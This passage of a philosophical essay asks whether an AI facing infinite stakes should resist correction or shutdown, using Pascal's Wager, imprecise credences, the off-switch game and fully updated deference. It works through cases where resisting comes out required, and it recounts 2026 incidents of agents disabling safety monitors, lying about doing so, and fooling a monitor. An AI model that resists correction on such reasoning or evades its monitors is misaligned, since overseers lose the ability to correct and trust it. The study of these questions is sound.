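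Askell considers similar evidence and leans the other way. A god who shuns believers would explain why God is hidden and why humans can follow the evidence, but Askell suspects that historical testimony about gods who love belief, together with our ability to calculate expected utilities, outweighs this evidence.

Duncan sometimes writes that the moral advantage cancels the scriptural one, but the argument supports only the weaker claim that we can't tell which is larger. Being unable to rank two probabilities doesn't show that they are equal. An AI that can't determine its residual asymmetry, unlike one that knows it is zero, doesn't know whether its finite reasons have any weight.

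### Simple and complex cluelessness

Greaves offers a way to tell these situations apart. Helping an old lady across the road delays other people by a few seconds, which can change which children are conceived, and one of those children might be the ancestor of a murderous 22nd-century dictator. But not helping her could have the same result. Greaves holds that each such story has a precise counterpart that is just as plausible, so you should give the two equal credence. In such cases of simple cluelessness, the unforeseeable effects don't change the difference in expected value between helping and not helping.

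Greaves claims only that, before acting, you have no reason to think a positive total effect is more likely than a negative one, or the reverse. The actual effects may not cancel. If each of 10,000 effects independently made the world better or worse by one unit, with even odds, the total would be about 80 units from zero on average.

Complex cluelessness has three features:

- You have some reasons to think that one act's unforeseeable consequences would tend to be substantially better than the other's.
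- You have some reasons to think the opposite.
- It is unclear how to weigh these reasons against each other.

Greaves's example is donating money for bednets that protect children from malaria. Saving children's lives affects the size of the population, both directly and through later birth rates, and there are reasonable arguments both that a larger population would be good and that it would be bad. The considerations that suggest overpopulation are quite different from those that suggest underpopulation, so the arguments aren't symmetrical. Greaves thinks no plausible principle requires you to have equal credence in a claim and its negation whenever the arguments are inconclusive.

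We can apply this to an AI by swapping "resist" and "defer" in a hypothesis about correction and checking whether the new hypothesis is as plausible as the original. Suppose the original is that someone runs our world as a simulation and will reward programs that escape correction. In the swapped version, the simulator will reward programs that accept correction. An AI that knows nothing about simulators may have no reason to find one hypothesis more plausible than the other, in which case its cluelessness is simple and equal credences are reasonable.

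The hypothesis of a permanent mistake fails this test. In the original story, the AI resists, so nobody inspects its faulty idea of bliss and the error lasts forever. In the swapped story, the AI defers, and the error lasts forever because the overseers inspect the system and miss it. That extra failure means the two stories aren't precise counterparts. There are also serious reasons on the other side, such as the possibility that the overseers would replace good values with bad ones, so this is a case of complex cluelessness. How much weight these reasons deserve depends on how well the AI knows its own values and how competent its overseers are.

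The many-gods reply needs equal credences, which are easiest to defend for invented gods and simulators, the hypotheses an AI has the least reason to take seriously. The permanent mistake is the most credible counter-hypothesis because it shares many premises with the wager, but those premises also make its probability depend on evidence. Even if every god had an exact opposite, the AI would still face the imbalance between the more credible hypotheses.

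*The Cluelessness Objection Revisited* (2019) argues that the distinction fails and that cluelessness is a bigger problem than Greaves believes. If so, equal credences might be hard to justify even for the simulators. One could also doubt that the simulators are perfectly symmetrical. An AI might reason that people who run simulations usually want them to keep working as designed, and so would rather reward obedience. That is a very weak reason, but with infinite stakes and precise credences it would be decisive.

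### Credences that cover a range

Perhaps the AI shouldn't have a precise credence in either hypothesis. An imprecise credence is a belief represented by a range of probabilities instead of one number. Philosophers represent an agent's beliefs by a set of probability functions, each assigning a precise probability to every proposition under consideration. Hájek and Jackson ask how likely it is that your neighbour has a can of tuna in the pantry. Few people would answer 0.6432, and many couldn't say whether the probability is above or below 0.5.

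Suppose, for illustration, that an AI's credence that resisting correction brings an infinite gain ranges from 1 to 4 in a billion, and its credence that resisting brings an equally large loss ranges from 2 to 3 in a billion. Suppose also that its set of credence functions includes every combination of values from the two ranges. The gain credence minus the loss credence then ranges from 1 − 3 = −2 to 4 − 2 = +2 in a billion. If the infinite gain is worth ω and deferring has no infinite prospects, some functions in the set make resisting infinitely better than deferring, and others make it infinitely worse.

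Maximizing expected utility no longer gives an answer, because which option has the highest expected utility depends on the function used. Neiva compares five replacement rules for Pascal's Wager, and Greaves discusses three for cluelessness, one of which is the same as maximality. The table applies these rules to the AI.

| Rule | When it permits an act | Resist? | Defer? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maximin | The act's lowest expected utility is at least as high as any other act's lowest | No | Yes |
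| Maximax | The act's highest expected utility is at least as high as any other act's highest | Yes | No |
| E-admissibility | The act is best according to at least one function | Yes | Yes |
| Maximality | No other act is better according to every function | Yes | Yes |
| Interval dominance | The act's highest expected utility is at least as high as every other act's lowest | Yes | Yes |
| Greaves's restrictive rule | No other act is better according to any function | No | No |
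| Greaves's supervaluational rule | The act is best according to every function; if only some functions agree, there is no fact of the matter | Indeterminate | Indeterminate |

Maximin gives the result most people concerned about AI safety would want, but it has an obvious weakness. Duncan (2003), in *Do Vague Probabilities Really Scotch Pascal's Wager?*, describes two free lottery tickets. One pays $100 for a red ball and $200 otherwise, and the other pays $99 for red and $10,000 otherwise. If you know nothing about the chances, maximin recommends the first ticket because its lowest payoff is one dollar higher.

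Duncan cites John Rawls's view that maximin is reasonable only when the probabilities are unknown or very insecure, the chosen option's worst case is still satisfactory, and the rejected options have intolerable worst cases. An AI's choice to defer could meet all three conditions in the example above, where deferring leads only to finite outcomes. But if the overseers might approve a flawed system, deferring also has some chance of leading to endless suffering, so its worst case is no longer satisfactory.

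Duncan also considers minimax regret, which compares how much expected utility you could lose by choosing each act instead of the other. Suppose that finite reasons favour deferring by 100 units. The largest possible regret is then 2ω/10⁹ + 100 for resisting and 2ω/10⁹ − 100 for deferring, so the AI should defer. But the finite reasons decide the choice only because the range from −2 to +2 is centred on zero. If the top of the loss range were 2.9 instead of 3, the difference would run from −1.9 to +2, and the AI should resist however strong the finite reasons for deferring. Minimax regret therefore also depends on an exact balance, here between the ends of the range. The same is true of a rule that gives equal weight to each act's best and worst expected utilities.

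The permissive rules in the table (E-admissibility, maximality and interval dominance) don't require an exact balance. Interval dominance is probably too permissive. In another of Duncan's examples, one lottery has an expected value between $0 and $2,000 and another between $1,999 and $5,997. The second is clearly better, but because the ranges overlap by a dollar, interval dominance permits either. E-admissibility and maximality are more plausible, and they always agree when there are only two acts.

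### Why slight evidence need not tip the case

Under the permissive rules, the AI can learn something without changing its decision. Suppose new evidence makes the infinite gain 10% more likely according to every credence function and leaves the probability of the loss unchanged. The probability of the gain now ranges from 1.1 to 4.4 in a billion. Subtracting the probability of the loss under each function gives a difference between −1.9 and +2.4 in a billion, so both acts are still permitted. If the AI had started with a precise credence of 2.5 in a billion for each outcome, the same evidence would have raised its credence in the gain to 2.75 in a billion, and it would have been required to resist.

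If stronger evidence more than triples every credence in the gain, the lowest of them exceeds the highest credence in the loss, and E-admissibility and maximality require resisting. If it cuts every credence in the gain by more than half, both rules require deferring.

This seems to better describe an AI that faces complex cluelessness. If you can't say whether your neighbour is more likely to own a can of tuna than a can opener, seeing them carry home a loaf of sandwich bread probably won't settle it. The bread is slight evidence for tuna, which would be enough if you had started with exactly equal credences, but you didn't.

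The drawback is that imprecise credences permit the AI to defer but don't require it to. Under some functions in its set, resisting is infinitely better, and no finite consideration can outweigh that. Finite reasons settle the choice only under the functions that make the gain and the loss exactly equally likely. An AI that resisted would therefore satisfy both E-admissibility and maximality. Its designers could add a rule that it must defer whenever both acts are permitted, and the AI could follow this rule consistently. But the many-gods reply was supposed to make such additions to its decision theory unnecessary.

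Greaves points out that calling both acts permitted also fails to explain why cluelessness is uncomfortable. A donkey between two equally good bales of hay can just pick one, and if both acts are permitted, the clueless person should be just as relaxed. Greaves finds the supervaluational rule more promising because, under it, the person wants to do what is permitted but there is no fact about which act that is. This may describe human unease better, but it gives an AI even less guidance.

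Elga (2010) argues in *Subjective Probabilities should be Sharp* that perfectly rational agents always have precise credences. Suppose one bet wins $15 if a claim is true and loses $10 if it's false, and a second bet has the payoffs reversed. Taking both guarantees a profit of $5. But someone whose credence in the claim runs from 0.1 to 0.8 may reject each bet when it's offered, because some probabilities in that range give it a negative expected value, and so miss the guaranteed profit.

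An AI that faces repeated decisions about correction could behave similarly. It might work hard to disable its shutdown switch on Monday, then let its overseers repair the switch on Tuesday. Both acts are permitted, but together they waste the AI's effort, since it never gains what resistance was supposed to bring. In *A Decision Theory for Imprecise Probabilities*, Susanna Rinard answers Elga by treating a set of probability functions like the possible meanings of a vague word. If Elga is right, though, the AI has to settle on one number for the gain and one for the loss, and it would be a remarkable coincidence if the two were equal.

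### Ranges that include zero

Imprecise credences can also threaten the original wager without any counter-hypothesis. Hájek (2000), in *Objecting vaguely to Pascal's wager*, considers an agnostic whose credence in God ranges from 0 to some number x. He compares the probability functions that represent this credence to a group of people. If one member is a strict atheist, with a credence of exactly 0, the group doesn't unanimously favour wagering for God.

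The same argument works for an AI whose credence in an infinite gain runs from 0 to 4 in a billion. Under the function that assigns the gain probability 0, only finite outcomes matter, and deferring may well be better. Under every other function, resisting has infinite expected utility. E-admissibility and maximality then permit both acts, while maximax still requires resisting, as Neiva shows for Pascal's case.

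Duncan's main objection is that such an agnostic is dogmatic, because a credence of 0 can never rise and so the range will always include 0. Duncan, who isn't a believer, says that a booming voice from the sky, followed by a proof of Goldbach's conjecture (a famous unsolved problem about prime numbers) written there, might change his mind. The agnostic in Hájek's example would also have to refuse to pay a penny for a bet that wins $100 million if God exists.

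Rinard replies to Hájek that the range shouldn't include 0. As Neiva explains, Rinard's principle extends regularity to every probability function in a rational agent's set, so none may assign probability 0 to a contingent proposition (one that could be either true or false). Bartha and Pasternack (2018), summarizing Rinard's chapter, give the example of a credence that is vague between 0 and 1/100 but excludes 0. Pascal's Wager still succeeds for someone with that credence.

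Hájek may be able to avoid Rinard's principle in the religious case, because it covers only contingent propositions and many philosophers think God's existence is either necessary or impossible. An AI can't make the same reply, because whether resisting a particular correction would lead to endless bliss is clearly contingent. It depends on physics and on what people and machines go on to do.

Neiva accepts Duncan's objection but doubts Rinard's principle. When an agent that follows Bayes's rule learns something for certain, its credence in the negation falls to 0, even though the negation is contingent. So the principle may be reasonable for an agent's starting credences but not for those it has after learning. This doesn't much help an AI that wants to dismiss the infinite gain, since it hasn't learned anything that rules the gain out. Hájek and Jackson mention that the lower end of the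 range could instead be infinitesimal. That would satisfy the demand for a positive credence, but it would again raise the question of whether the infinitesimal is small enough to offset the infinite stake.

An AI with opposed hypotheses doesn't need a credence range that includes zero for either one. In the earlier example, its credences in the gain and the loss were both definitely positive, and only the difference between them could be zero. It can therefore accept everything Duncan and Rinard say about dogmatism and still be permitted to defer. This makes the many-gods reply combined with imprecise credences considerably stronger than Hájek's argument alone.

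But the ranges can't be as wide as the AI likes. In *Against Radical Credal Imprecision*, Rinard rejects the view that someone with no evidence about a claim should have a credence ranging from 0 to 1, arguing that it conflicts with plausible judgments about which claims are more likely than others and can make learning from experience impossible. An AI that used such ranges for every claim about infinite payoffs would always be permitted to defer, but only because no evidence could change its mind.

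A still more extreme option is to have no credence at all. Hájek and Jackson discuss the idea that God may be so far beyond human understanding that no probability, precise or imprecise, is appropriate. Pascal's expected utility then can't be calculated, because there is no probability to multiply the infinite value by. An AI might think the same about what happens over an endless future, but most of the considerations that bear on correction are less mysterious. An AI can learn how often training produces the wrong values and how often overseers notice. If it has opinions about those things, it's hard to see why it should have none about whether resisting makes a permanent mistake more likely.

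## Evidence that could tip the balance

An AI can have evidence about its own values and about how well its overseers judge them. The best-known model of how it should use that evidence, from *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016), has only finite stakes. The model describes when a robot would choose to leave its off switch working.

### A veto worth having

The robot in the game wants whatever a human wants, but doesn't know exactly what that is. It can take an action at once, switch itself off, or propose the action and wait for the human to either allow it or switch the robot off. Being off is worth 0.

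In *Off-Switching Not Guaranteed*, Neth (2025) explains the game with an example from the computer scientist Stuart Russell. Rob is an AI assistant deciding whether to book an expensive hotel for Alice. As far as Rob knows, the booking is equally likely to have any value to her from −40 to 60, so booking without asking has an expected utility of 10. If Rob asks first, there is a 60% chance that the value is positive and Alice approves, and the average value in those cases is 30. Otherwise she refuses and gets 0. Asking first therefore has an expected utility of (0.6 × 30) + (0.4 × 0) = 18.

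Rob gains 8 by giving Alice a veto, because she blocks the bad bookings and allows the good ones. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that if the human always decides correctly, deferring is never worse than the robot's other options, and is strictly better if the robot thinks the action might turn out either good or bad. This holds even when the robot is confident. If the value runs from −10 to 90, Rob is 90% sure that Alice will like the hotel, but asking is still worth 40.5 on average, compared with 40 for booking.

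The veto is useful only because it depends on what is good for Alice. If the off switch worked at random, like a lightning strike, waiting could never beat the better of acting and switching off. When the robot's uncertainty about the action's value follows a bell curve with mean μ and standard deviation σ, the advantage of deferring is

σ² × (how strongly approval responds to the true value) − |μ| × (chance that the human overrules the robot's best guess).

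If a robot is certain of the value, σ is 0, so the first term disappears and the robot has no reason to defer to anyone who might be wrong. Sometimes this is the right result, as when Hadfield-Menell and colleagues imagine a self-driving car taking an unaccompanied toddler to preschool. It would be irresponsible for the car to offer the toddler a big red off switch.

### Fallible humans and faulty robots

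Neth drops the assumption that Alice's answer always reflects what she wants. Rob might mishear her, or she might be lying, perhaps even to herself. Let ε be the probability that her answer is wrong. When Rob is 90% confident about the hotel, asking is worth 40.5 − 41ε, so he should book without asking if ε is above about 1.2%. In Russell's original example, asking is worth 18 − 26ε, and the threshold is about 31% because Rob starts out much less sure.

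*A Game-Theoretic Analysis of The Off-Switch Game* (Wängberg, Böörs and colleagues, 2017) treats human error more generally. In its analysis, the robot should act without asking when the expected gains lost to mistaken vetoes exceed the expected losses prevented by correct ones. This depends on how likely the action is to be good, how much is at stake either way, and how often the human chooses correctly when the action is good and when it is bad.

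An AI can also underestimate the human. Benavoli and colleagues consider someone who cares about two things and can't rank two options because each is better on one of them. If forced to choose, this person may pick one option today and the other tomorrow. An AI that assumes a single scale of value will take this inconsistency for error, which weakens its reason to defer. Developers commonly collect training data through this kind of forced choice.

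Neth also questions whether an AI will want to learn what its overseers think. I. J. Good proved that free information never lowers the expected utility of a decision, but his theorem covers only agents who maximize expected utility and are certain they will update by Bayes's rule. An AI that gives extra weight to worst cases or has imprecise credences can rationally refuse free information. So the imprecise credences that permit an AI to defer despite opposed infinite stakes might also make it less willing to consult anyone.

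Even an AI that wants to learn may not defer. If Rob, the AI, is 90% confident that booking the hotel is right and Alice's answers are wrong 2% of the time, he should book it whatever she says.

Carey (2017), in *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework*, looks at errors in the robot instead. In cooperative inverse reinforcement learning (CIRL), the approach behind the off-switch game, an AI infers a person's goals from the person's actions. Carey's AI can take a safe action worth 1 or a risky one that is equally likely to gain 2 or lose 50. There is a 10% chance that its designers made a sign error, which makes it expect a gain of 54 when it would really lose 50. An AI with this error takes the risky action and ignores an order to shut down. The loss of 50 therefore happens 5% of the time and reduces the expected value by 2.5. This is more than the most anyone can gain from the game, so no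 human strategy gives the game a positive expected value.

Carey's AI is uncertain about what the human wants, as proposed in the off-switch game, but it is certain about the code that interprets the human. If the designers hard-code it to obey the shutdown order, the human can get an expected 0.9 from the game, as long as the AI can't avoid the situation in which the order takes effect. Carey concludes that shutdown should depend on a small module that engineers can verify, rather than on whether the AI thinks obeying is worthwhile.

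### Fully updated deference

In the off-switch game, the robot can learn what the human wants only from the human. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledge that if the robot had other sources, it might disable its off switch, learn what it needs to know and then decide for itself. Researchers at MIRI have developed this into a general objection called the problem of fully updated deference.

*CHAI, Assistance Games, And Fully-Updated Deference* (2022), a post on the blog Astral Codex Ten, describes an AI that has three equally likely theories about what humans want: blue paperclips, red paperclips or yellow staples. The AI starts making blue paperclips, and its programmer shouts and lunges for the off switch, which is strong evidence against blue paperclips. The AI could now guess between the other two theories, or split production between them, and expect about 50% of the possible value.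 Letting the programmer turn it off is better if the humans would then achieve more than half of what the AI is ultimately trying to achieve.

But the AI could also refuse to be turned off, find out whether people want red paperclips or yellow staples, and then make whichever they want. If it can do this, it gets nearly everything it wants. Its uncertainty gave it a reason to consult people, but that reason is gone once it has learned what it can from them. An AI that expects to reach this point later already has a reason to protect itself.

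The hotel example illustrates this with hypothetical numbers. Suppose Alice gives the wrong answer 10% of the time, so asking her is worth 18 − 2.6 = 15.4. If Rob could read her emails and work out what she wants with a 2% error rate, deciding for itself would be worth about 17.5. Rob would then do better to read the emails and prevent Alice from canceling the booking.

Russell debated the objection with Eliezer Yudkowsky of MIRI in the same post. Russell argued that an AI becomes certain of a terrible goal only if its designers gave the right goal a starting probability of zero. An AI with better starting probabilities would act cautiously and ask permission, even to keep observing if that might do some harm. Yudkowsky replied that the AI doesn't have to be certain. It stops asking once it expects the benefit of further evidence to be smaller than the loss from gathering it, and he thinks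 that any learning rule we know how to write down would leave it far from human values at that point. According to the post, the crux is whether an AI's model of what people want could be wrong in a way that no evidence would correct.

Yudkowsky has the stronger argument about correction, because overseers want an off switch for cases in which the design went wrong. Russell may be right that a well-designed AI would learn our values accurately enough, but we would have little need to correct such an AI.

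### The same choice with infinite stakes

None of these models includes infinite values, so the following extension is an illustration. Suppose that resisting correction leads to an infinite good with probability r, and otherwise to an equally large infinite loss. Deferring leads to the same good with probability h, and otherwise to the same loss. The net infinite chance of resisting is r − (1 − r) = 2r − 1, and that of deferring is 2h − 1. The difference between them is

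(2r − 1) − (2h − 1) = 2(r − h).

If r is larger than h, the AI should resist, and if h is larger, it should defer. As with any residual asymmetry, the size of the difference doesn't matter, so an AI with r = 0.6 and h = 0.600000000001 should defer no matter how large a finite loss that causes.

The same thing happens if rejecting a system leaves only finite prospects, as switching it off does in the original game. Suppose an AI has a 90% chance of being a good system, which would produce endless bliss if left alone, and a 10% chance of being a flawed one, which would produce endless suffering. The overseers would reject a flawed system 80% of the time and a good one 5% of the time. Deferring then prevents endless suffering with probability 0.1 × 0.8 = 0.08 and forfeits endless bliss with probability 0.9 × 0.05 = 0.045, so the AI should defer. If the overseers would instead reject a good system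 10% of the time, the probability of forfeiting bliss rises to 0.09, and the AI should resist. This is Wängberg and colleagues' condition with infinite stakes on both sides.

In the hotel example, a wrong choice in a close call does little harm. If Alice's error rate is 1.3%, asking her is the wrong choice, but it loses only about 0.03 units. With infinite stakes, the expected loss from a wrong choice is infinite even in a close call, and nobody can estimate to within a percentage point, let alone a trillionth, how often overseers reject good systems.

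Infinite stakes also make fully updated deference more of a problem. In ordinary cases, taking control in order to learn takes time and effort, which might outweigh what the AI gains by deciding for itself. But delaying an endless good is only a finite loss, so the AI could spend a million years studying human values before it does anything else. For the same reason, it can't object to the overseers' inspections merely because they are slow; it has to believe that the overseers will make the final outcome worse.

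Some AIs would believe this automatically. Clark (2026) argues in *The Veto Variable* that any AI that regards its goal as settled will see the human power to override it as a drawback, even if the goal is benevolent. A goal of human welfare rules out killing the people who hold the veto, but not quietly arranging for them never to use it. Such an AI sets r close to 1, so any appreciable chance that the overseers get things wrong gives it a reason to resist.

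Clark's definition of "settled" requires the AI to be sure both that it has the right goal and that it won't make mistakes pursuing it. This allows for deference in more cases than the off-switch game does, because an AI that is certain of its goal can still doubt its competence, as it does on the permanent-mistake hypothesis.

### What an AI should infer from being persuaded

If an AI is about to resist correction, the fact that it finds the case for resisting convincing is also evidence. If AIs with flawed values are more likely to be convinced than AIs with sound values, the AI should take being convinced as a sign that its own values are flawed.

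In an example with invented numbers, an AI starts out 90% confident that its values are sound. It thinks a sound AI in its position would have a 1% chance of being persuaded to resist correction, and a flawed one a 20% chance. Out of 1,000 such AIs, 9 of the 900 sound ones and 20 of the 100 flawed ones would be persuaded. Only 9 of the 29 persuaded AIs would have sound values, so an AI that finds itself persuaded should lower its confidence from 90% to 31%.

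| Chance that a sound AI is persuaded | Sound AIs persuaded | Flawed AIs persuaded | Probability that a persuaded AI is sound |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 9 | 20 | 31% |
| 2.2% | 20 | 20 | 50% |
| 5% | 45 | 20 | 69% |
| 20% | 180 | 20 | 90% |

Suppose also that resisting goes right exactly when the AI is sound, and that deferring goes right half the time. If the first column is 1%, r is 0.31 and h is 0.5, so the AI should defer. If it is 5%, r is 0.69, so the AI should resist. Changing one guess from 1% to 5% reverses a decision with infinite stakes, and nobody has data on which figure is closer to the truth.

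(A fixed h is a simplification. Overseers might fail to notice that a system is flawed, so an AI that has just become more suspicious of itself should probably lower its estimate of h as well. It should usually lower h by less than r, since the overseers at least have an opportunity to find the flaw.)

The 1% should be much higher when the case for resisting is obvious. If the overseers were openly planning to turn the AI into a torturer, sound AIs would be about as likely as flawed ones to want to resist, so the AI would learn very little about itself from being persuaded. In less obvious cases, an AI might still object that it was persuaded because the argument is good, and that AIs with good values and good reasoning would accept it too. But it can't assume that the argument is good in order to estimate how many sound AIs would accept it, because a flawed AI would make the same assumption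 and feel equally sure.

The AI also has to supply the 1% and the 20% itself, and whatever is wrong with its values may affect the numbers it chooses. An AI that wants to escape has a motive to choose 5%. Its overseers could give it figures from tests on other systems, if they had any, but a clever AI can usually find a reason why its own situation is different.

### What the 2026 incidents suggest

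Recent incidents give some indication of how AIs reason when evidence conflicts with what they are trying to do. In September 2026, Anthropic, the maker of the Claude models, published an assessment of four incidents in which Claude broke into real outside systems during security exercises. The instructions described the exercises as simulations without internet access, but the models were connected to the real internet.

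In the most serious case, Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to PyPI, the public repository for most Python software, and 15 systems installed it. The model repeatedly wrote that it was in a simulation, despite considerable evidence that it wasn't. When Anthropic's researchers reran parts of the incident with clearer evidence, the model was more likely to mention possible harm but mostly carried on. It stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. Anthropic calls this "biased reasoning", meaning the model interpreted evidence selectively in ways that justified what it was doing.

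The researchers also showed some of the same evidence to separate copies of Mythos 5, without the history of the task. These copies were much more likely to recognize a real system. An AI that feels persuaded to resist could likewise give the evidence to a copy that doesn't know which answer would favour resisting. This might expose a biased reading of the facts, but not bad values, because the copy would share them.

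The cases at OpenAI are more closely related to correction. The Korea Times' *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own safety monitors* (2026) describes two from October. One agent switched off security alerts while repairing a testing system, after being told not to send messages on the workplace chat app. Another removed its monitor while copying code from a different project, then told the programmer that it hadn't. OpenAI said it didn't yet have a satisfying explanation and couldn't tell whether the agents were following instructions too zealously or tending to evade monitoring.

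No one has suggested that any of these systems was reasoning about infinite stakes. Anthropic found no sign in its four incidents of goals beyond the assigned task or of attempts to evade oversight, and OpenAI describes its models' earlier break-in at the AI company Hugging Face as an unintended by-product of trying to solve a test. The incidents still give an AI reason to be modest about r, because a leading model that can convince itself that the real internet is fake in order to finish an exercise could also convince itself that its escape would be good for the universe.

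The same incidents show overseers making mistakes. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) explains that Claude had internet access because another company's test environment was misconfigured. Anthropic's pre-release tests gave no warning of such serious misbehaviour, and its first search for incidents missed one of the four. In July it described the cases it had found as closer to operational failures, and it later concluded that it had relied too heavily on the model's stated beliefs. When Anthropic tested one of its newer automated monitors on the Mythos 5 transcript, the monitor accepted the model's argument that everything was simulated and did not flag the transcript.

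Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that OpenAI missed or failed to act on several signs that its models were breaking out of their test environments. A monitoring tool raised an alert on June 27, and the Hugging Face breach followed in July.

An AI that read all this could fairly conclude that h is well below 1, but it should compare the overseers' record with that of its own judgment, not with perfection. Anthropic later searched about 481 million transcripts, found no further incidents as serious as the four, and publicly revised its explanation. Overseers can raise h by finding their mistakes later, provided that they can still correct them. The models in these incidents had a worse record of noticing their own errors. One internal research model did stop its attack when it realized that its target was real, but that may have been luck, since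 it continued the attack in most of the reruns that Anthropic started from partway through the incident.

### Errors that last

Neth adapts an example from Russell in which an AI is quite confident in a plan to stop climate change that would permanently turn the sky orange. The AI goes ahead without asking because people might give the wrong answer. We would most want it to ask in a case like this, because nobody could undo its mistake, whereas people who wrongly refuse can usually change their minds later.

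This is a strong argument for deferring, but it works only if a wrong correction is easier to undo than wrong resistance. Overseers can also make permanent mistakes, such as replacing good values with bad ones that nobody changes back. The off-switch game omits this possibility because it gives the off state a value of 0 regardless of what the robot was like. Even an ordinary shutdown could have a permanent effect if the good system was the only thing stopping a worse one.

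How likely a mistaken correction is to be permanent depends partly on what the overseers do. If they keep a copy of the old system, they can restore it when they discover that the new one is worse. A good AI that trusts them to do this can expect to lose only time by deferring. The copy is no help if the new system, or the people who control it, can prevent the restoration. Protecting the copies as well as the off switch would therefore give a good AI more reason to defer.

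The comparison also has to cover later decisions, because an AI that defers today leaves its overseers to make many more corrections. Suppose, again as an illustration, that they have a 1% chance each decade of making a permanent and terrible mistake. The chance that they avoid one for 100 decades is 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37%, and over an endless future it falls to zero. If they learn from experience and the risk halves each decade, the chance that they never make such a mistake is about 98%.

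The AI has to apply the same test to itself. If it resists successfully, it will go on modifying itself, building successors and making irreversible decisions, and a constant risk of 1% per decade would eventually bring its own chance of avoiding disaster down to zero as well. For r to be larger than h, the AI needs a reason to think its risk of permanent error would fall faster without overseers than with them, and having fewer people check its work would not obviously have that effect.

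## Decision rules that limit a small imbalance

When the stakes are infinite, whether an AI should resist correction depends on differences in probability too small for anyone to measure. Designers could instead give the AI a decision rule under which a tiny difference has only a tiny effect.

### A ceiling on utility

A bounded utility function is one option. Suppose an AI's utilities can't go above 10⁹ or below −10⁹. Endless bliss then counts for at most 10⁹ and endless suffering for at least −10⁹. If the net infinite chance of resisting is 10⁻¹² higher than that of deferring, the difference is worth at most

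10⁻¹² × 10⁹ = 0.001 units.

If resisting also loses 100 units of ordinary value, the AI should defer. The ceiling also removes ∞ − ∞ and the higher orders of infinity, because every outcome now has a finite value.

This works only if the asymmetry is small compared with the ceiling. An asymmetry of one in a million would be worth 1,000 units, so the AI should then resist even though resisting loses 100. A ceiling also doesn't change the finite reasons, so if those favour resisting, the AI will still resist.

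Designers might respond by lowering the ceiling, but then the AI becomes insensitive to large differences that matter. Baker (2024), in *Expected Choiceworthiness and Fanaticism*, describes an agent with a credence of 0.49 in a moral theory on which 100,000 units are at stake, and 0.51 in a rival theory on which 10,000 are. With a utility function that levels off at 100, both stakes are worth almost exactly 100, so the agent follows the rival theory. If an AI used the same function with a ceiling of a billion, and each life saved counted as one unit before levelling off, saving eight billion people instead of two billion would be worth only about 36 million more units.

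Tarsney (2023), in *Against Anti-Fanaticism*, points out a less obvious weakness in that ordinary losses also shrink near the ceiling. Suppose the AI is 99.9999% sure that endless bliss will happen whatever it does. In those futures its utility is already at the ceiling, so losing 100 units makes no difference. The loss matters only in the remaining one-in-a-million cases, so the expected loss is 0.0001 units. An extra 10⁻¹² chance of bliss is still worth up to 0.001 units, so the AI should resist.

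Few AIs would have good grounds for that much confidence. But if the asymmetry is one in a billion, slightly more than 99% confidence is enough. Bounded utility therefore limits how much a small imbalance is worth, but it doesn't guarantee that ordinary drawbacks will outweigh it.

Ceilings also face a moral objection. Bradley Monton, whom Baker quotes, observes that one can always add more orphans who would benefit from a decision, and that each matters just as much as the others. An AI with a ceiling would eventually treat further orphans as worth almost nothing. Designers might accept this in return for safer behaviour, but they would be giving the AI values that many people think are mistaken.

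### Ignoring small probabilities

Monton prefers to ignore sufficiently small probabilities. This idea goes back at least to a letter Nicolaus Bernoulli wrote in 1714, and Nicholas Smith has also revived it. If an AI treated every probability below one in a million as 0, an infinite wager less likely than that would have no effect.

The rule has to specify which probability the AI compares with the cut-off. For example, an AI might have 100 separate hypotheses on which resisting brings endless bliss, each with a credence of 4 in 100 million, and one on which resisting brings endless suffering, with a credence of 3.5 in a million. In this example, deferring has no infinite prospects, and the AI has no upper limit on utility.

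| What the AI compares with the cut-off | What it keeps | What it should do |
|---|---|---|
| Each hypothesis | Only the suffering hypothesis | Defer, whatever the finite cost |
| The total for bliss and the total for suffering | Bliss at 4 in a million and suffering at 3.5 in a million | Resist, whatever the finite cost |
| The difference between the totals | Nothing, since the difference is 0.5 in a million | Follow finite reasons |

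Testing each hypothesis separately is the least defensible of these, because the AI could reverse the answer by describing its 100 routes to bliss as one. And if it distinguished ten million equally likely futures, it would have to ignore all of them and would have nothing to base a decision on.

Smith's preferred version avoids that result, but it doesn't help here. As Wilkinson explains, for any gamble with finitely many outcomes, Smith sets the cut-off below the probability of the least likely one. An AI with a finite decision table would therefore still consider every outcome, however unlikely. The version does deal with the St. Petersburg and Pasadena games, which have infinitely many possible outcomes.

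Using totals leads to what philosophers call tail discounting. The AI ignores the very best outcomes of each act, up to some total probability such as 0.01%, and does the same with the very worst. In the example, this removes both the bliss and the suffering. But it fails if bliss is fairly likely under both acts. Suppose deferring has a 30% chance of leading to endless bliss, and resisting has a chance one in a trillion higher. After the AI cuts 0.01% from each end, both acts still have a nearly 30% chance of bliss, and the chance is still slightly higher for resisting.

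Tarsney thinks that in nearly every case of practical interest, the choice slightly changes a probability that is already substantial. A voter's candidate, for example, already has a reasonable chance of winning, and one vote makes it very slightly larger. An AI that might be left unchanged, restored later or replaced by a good successor may also have a substantial chance of the infinite good whether it resists or defers, with only a small difference between the two chances.

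Tarsney describes a rule called quantile discounting, which limits differences between acts. It lines up each act's outcomes from worst to best, as Meacham's method does, and compares the acts at every percentile. If one act is better over only a tiny range of percentiles and the other is better over a large enough range, the agent ignores the tiny range. In the 30% example, resisting is better over a range of one in a trillion. Deferring is better over nearly 70% because it avoids the ordinary harm of resistance, so the AI defers.

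This is the result the many-gods reply was meant to establish, and it doesn't require an exact balance. But the rule can make preferences circular. Tarsney's proof uses a chain of gambles, and a version with three equally likely states is enough to show how it works.

| Gamble | State 1 | State 2 | State 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| B | 1 | 5 | 5 |
| C | 2 | 2 | 6 |
| D | 3 | 3 | 3 |

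Suppose an agent lines up each option's outcomes from worst to best and ignores an advantage that covers only a third of the percentiles. It prefers B to A, because B is better over the other two-thirds. For the same reason, it prefers C to B and D to C. But A is worth 4 and D is worth 3, both for certain, so it also prefers A to D.

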